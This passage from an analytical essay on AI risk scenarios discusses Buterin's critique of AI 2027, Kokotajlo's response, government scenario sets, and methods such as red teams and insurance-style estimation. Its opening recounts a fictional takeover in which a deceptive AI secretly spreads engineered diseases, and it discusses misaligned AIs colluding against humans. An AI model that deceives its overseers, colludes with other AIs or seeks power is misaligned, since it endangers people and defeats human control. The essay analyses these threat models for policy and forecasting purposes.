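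In the race ending, the AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin estimated how much ordinary defences could slow an airborne disease. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling infected people quickly enough for them to isolate by 3, and strengthening the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so a cut that large would reduce this to one or fewer, and outbreaks would die out.

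The factor of 3 is doubtful here, because the disease in the story gives its victims no warning. Without that factor, the total falls to 6, and a disease as contagious as measles would keep spreading. To address this, Buterin proposes using sensors to look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment, which would reveal a new virus before anyone fell ill. He argues that an AI might not try an attack it expected to partly fail, though he doesn't claim that humanity would come through such an attack unharmed.

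These defences depend on three conditions. Police and armies must not all answer to the same AI, that AI must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not persuade people that defending themselves is unnecessary. Buterin thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage over hackers, because developers with equally good tools can find bugs before they release the software. To counter persuasion, he suggests giving people their own AI to warn them about manipulation, starting with politicians and civil servants.

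In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with Buterin that longer timelines would leave more room for defences and that relying on a single dominant AI would be dangerous. He also expected real events to be messier than the story, which the team had written "under pressure to keep things simple and wordcount low". But he didn't accept that the story contradicted itself. In his version of events, the leading companies spend 2028 buying up, joining or crushing their rivals, so the AIs that invent the cures are also the ones plotting against humanity, and they could neglect any defence that might stop them. He admitted that the team hadn't specified this in the scenario.

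The review therefore exposed the text's unstated assumption that no capable and trustworthy AI would exist outside the dominant group. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, although at least one would still need an AI that shared human goals. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thought even a six-month gap might be fine, because the leading AI would need years to build the factories and robots for a takeover. Others replied that several misaligned AIs might join forces and share the spoils. Davidson thought one of them might equally well betray the others to humans for a reward.

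Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write a rival version of the scenario, about five pages long, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defences before the hostile AIs can interfere. Kokotajlo didn't promise to change the original, but he regretted its title and said he should have listened to a colleague who wanted to call it "AI 2028".

In reply to another critic, the AI Futures Project defended its forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027. It argued that the poll's results are hard to shift, and that only 1% had recently named climate change. Critics can dispute a forecast like this because it is so specific.

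Buterin's argument affects how much harm a takeover would do more than how likely it is. In the invented ranking, a takeover had an expected toll of 8 million deaths. If he persuaded an official that an AI in power would kill everyone only half the time, and that otherwise most people would survive, the toll would fall to about 4 million. But the same filters and sensors would also protect against an engineered pandemic. If they halved the pandemic's expected toll from 20 million to 10 million, it would still rank first, with 2.5 times the takeover's toll, as before.

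### Sets of contrasting stories

Reading several scenarios is another way to reduce the influence of any one of them. On 15 June 2026 the British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set for government officials.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of mental tasks | Little disruption, and security measures contain most harms |
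| Open Frontier | The same | Wide use, considerable job losses, and many harms that security measures struggle to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most mental tasks | An economic boom in which people stay involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Widespread job losses, with most of the profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at nearly all mental tasks | Strong growth, a race between countries, and severe risks from misaligned AI |

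The method dates from the first version of the set, which officials wrote in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five questions that were important and very uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Two extreme answers to each question gave 32 combinations. They threw out the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five that were the most varied and informative. The 2026 version keeps the method but treats job losses as a sixth question.

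*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), covers a similar range. Its five scenarios run from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion, and each has two endings. CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine, including whether AI can automate its own research and whether one developer is well ahead of the rest. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations, which CFG cut to about ten. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. Two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the scenarios are not a fully independent check on it.

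Neither set of scenarios comes with probabilities. The British team put them outside the project's scope, and CFG considered them but decided to concentrate on the choices that lead to each future. Leaving them out makes sense for testing policies, but readers may infer probabilities from the number of scenarios. The British team chose its five scenarios for their variety, so an official would be wrong to give one of them, Take-Off, a 20% chance. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, because it thought them less useful to policymakers, not because it thought them unlikely. The British scenarios also assume no new action by the British government, so they describe harms that might happen without it.

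An official can't simply assign probabilities to the British scenarios and scale them to total 100% either, because according to the document that presents them, the real future will combine parts of several scenarios or move from one to another.

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution report, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) argue that people given several scenarios often still anchor on one. They may choose the one that fits their existing beliefs, or the one that scares them most, since strong fear makes people pay less attention to probability. Several scenarios on the same question can also leave officials less sure how likely any of them is.

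A set of scenarios can also be less varied than it looks. Montgomery and Nelson cite Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, an event that was very unlikely. They add that planning for a surprise attack encouraged the government to keep missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. Critics of AI scenarios fear this kind of harm, which in this case came from a large set of scenarios.

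They recommend including ordinary futures alongside exotic ones, bringing in experts, and changing as little as possible about the present world. The last recommendation could rule out useful scenarios. One of their examples of too large a change was a scenario that relies on machine-learning methods that don't yet exist, and Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which got a lot right about AI agents, would have had trouble passing that test.

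Montgomery and Nelson don't report a trial of AI scenarios, but researchers have tested scenario planning in other settings. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that management students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is useful because most people's ranges are too narrow. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that reading scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts, though those who read conflicting scenarios also gave wider ranges. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made management students less sensitive to the wording of a choice. None of these results shows that scenarios made forecasts more accurate. Tetlock did compare forecasts with events, and found that his scenario exercises made the most open-minded experts less accurate.

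Real managers can react badly to scenarios too. In 2002 Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright described a scenario exercise with the senior managers of a publishing company. The managers found the futures they imagined so threatening that they avoided making a decision, blamed others and found reasons to carry on as before. An official who reads five alarming stories about AI could react the same way.

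Sets of scenarios are probably safer when nobody uses them to judge probability. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes a July 2026 workshop for unions, companies and campaign groups that used one slow and one fast scenario for 2030. Participants imagined living in each, then worked out what they would have to start doing in 2026 to get a better result in either. A measure that helps in both scenarios is a good choice whichever one an official thinks more likely.

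As with *AI 2027*, events can rule out some scenarios in a set. In CFG's plateau scenario, investment dries up and progress stalls by late 2026. But according to the British report, the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and progress has not stalled since.

### Separating storytellers from estimators

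*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests having one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the two teams would repeat the process.

Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into three classes: those nobody has imagined, those that have been imagined but have not happened, and those that have happened. Writers move events from the first class to the second. Without writers, analysts can only extend the record of past disasters, which for AI is short. They call this the Lucretius problem, the habit of expecting only the kinds of trouble people have already seen.

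The underwriters' calculation starts from a standard insurance formula. Total losses up to a time t are

X(t) = Z1 + Z2 + ... + ZN(t)

where N(t) is the number of events by then and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss.

Suppose that familiar AI accidents happen once every two years and cost $1 billion each, or $0.5 billion a year on average. Writers then describe two new disasters. Underwriters give one a 1% chance per year and a cost of $100 billion, and the other a 0.1% chance per year and a cost of $1 trillion. Each adds $1 billion a year in expected cost, bringing the total to $2.5 billion. An analyst who counted only past accidents would have missed four-fifths of that total.

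If the stories had made the underwriters think both disasters were three times as likely as they really are, the estimate would be $6.5 billion. That is $4 billion too high, while the cautious analyst's estimate was $2 billion too low. The two errors would be equal if the underwriters doubled the true probabilities, so in a simple case like this, guessing at imagined disasters is more accurate than ignoring them as long as the guesses are less than double the true values. The limit is higher if there are also disasters that nobody has imagined. None of the AI messages that researchers have tested doubled people's average estimates, though most of those people started with high estimates.

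Carpenter and colleagues favour keeping the scenario writers independent of the underwriters who estimate the risk. The AI Futures Project unintentionally gives a good reason for this when it warns scenario writers that an event they have described in painstaking detail may seem too likely to them. Someone who has spent a year writing about a takeover is badly placed to estimate its chances. Underwriters have no stake in the story, but the detail may sway them too, because they have to read it and Carpenter and colleagues want it to be "thick" with causes and possible countermeasures. An easy precaution would be to give half the underwriters a one-paragraph summary instead and compare the two sets of estimates.

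The proposal builds on an exercise that American insurers already do. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme to share the cost of insuring against terrorism, and the government now asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb exploded at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 at a named street corner in Atlanta. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137. The blast spread the caesium over a radius of 200 metres, and the wind carried it about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

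An insurer needs the details in this story, because it can't tell which of its policies would pay out without knowing the street and the wind direction. The details are also unlikely to inflate anyone's sense of the danger, because the insurer is estimating the cost of the attack, not its probability. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both, and the probability is the harder one. Insurers have some record of terrorist attacks, but none of an AI takeover.

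An experiment can sometimes supply evidence about a single step in a scenario. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, some with the help of an AI chatbot. The chatbot made little difference to how workable their plans were. Underwriters could have used that result only briefly. According to the British government's report, by 2025 AI systems had crossed a threshold at which they substantially raised the risk of severe misuse.

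Nobody has yet run the full process on AI catastrophes and checked the estimates against events. The evidence for the process is a mathematical model, whose results depend on its assumptions.

### Writing a policy into a story

The AI Futures Project tests policies through scenario scrutiny, in which a policy's supporters have to write a plausible story where the policy makes things better. They keep asking what happens next and whether each government and company in the story is acting in its own interest.

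This can expose several kinds of fault. A call for "democratic" AI development may have no content once somebody has to say who does what. A promise to retrain workers may fail because AI can also do the jobs they are retraining for. A plan to win a race against China may include no steps for after the win. A law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause may not stop a company in a race from using an AI it doesn't trust.

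The method changed the team's own plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could replace the best programmers. While writing the story, they noticed that neither country would trust the other without a way to check compliance, and that much of the technology for checking didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which also became one of their real-world policy priorities.

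The plan became the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a story in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Under the deal, all new AI research moves to data centres that publish everything they do, where inspectors from several countries can watch. Each government can destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses. The team worries that computing power would have grown enormously by that point. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that a hundred times as much computing power would make AI research ten times as fast, so a collapse could start a much faster race than the one the deal had prevented.

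Over a year of work, the authors also missed political weaknesses that outsiders later found. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regretted having almost nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious rules at home are a more realistic first step and would make a deal easier to get. He also thought that another researcher, Richard Ngo, might be right that the story reinforced the idea of a race with China, when it might be better to say that nobody can win such a race. A reader who praised the story's detail asked why an American government that feared the AI companies wouldn't simply take them over, as it has taken over private firms before. Semafor reported other criticism, which was motivated by support for faster AI development.

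The team also revised its estimates quickly in response to events. After the attack on Hugging Face, it raised its estimated probability that governments would adopt its plan from 15% to 18%, and lowered its estimated probability of an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%.

The AI Futures Project admits that passing the test isn't enough to make a policy good, just as a proper blueprint isn't enough to earn a builder the contract. It also warns that scenarios may lead readers to argue about unimportant details and writers to become too confident or too attached to one future. It recommends policies that would also work in other plausible futures. Kokotajlo wants governments to go further and hold war games in which someone's job is to break the plan. This would combine scenario scrutiny with a red team.

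### Which error each method can catch

Some of these methods guard mainly against an inflated probability, others against a neglected threat or an unworkable policy.

| Method | Error it is best suited to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate or red team | Inflated probability, if the critics doubt the story | Laboratory experiments, some of which scored accuracy, but none on AI scenarios |
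| Premortem | Too much confidence in a plan | Small experiments that counted reasons or measured confidence |
| Set of scenarios | Neglected threats | Mixed experiments, with worse forecasts in Tetlock's exercises |
| Separate storytellers and estimators | Both | A mathematical model and a partial precedent in insurance |
| Scenario scrutiny | Unworkable policies | The authors' own examples |

Of these checks, criticism has the best experimental support, and sincere criticism probably works better than assigned criticism. But the studies that measured accuracy used tasks with a known answer, such as predicting a number from clues. Nobody has tested whether hearing Buterin's objections would bring a reader's estimate of AI takeover closer to the truth, and nobody could score such a test because the right estimate isn't known.

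An official who has read only *AI 2027* mostly needs someone to criticize the scenario, but one whose department has never considered how AI could go wrong would gain more from a varied set of scenarios. Those scenarios might add a danger to the department's list of risks, but they could then lead officials to overrate it.

Of these methods, only separating writers from estimators checks the ranking itself, because the same underwriters can estimate the probability and cost of every threat. It would be a good test of Kokotajlo's own ranking. He told Lawfare that his team's list of problems with superintelligence starts with loss of control, followed by concentration of power, a world war, job losses and, fifth, threats such as terrorists with bioweapons. His team has spent years writing stories about the first problem. Underwriters who had not read those stories could estimate the first and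 fifth from descriptions of equal length, which would show whether they rank the two in the same order he does.
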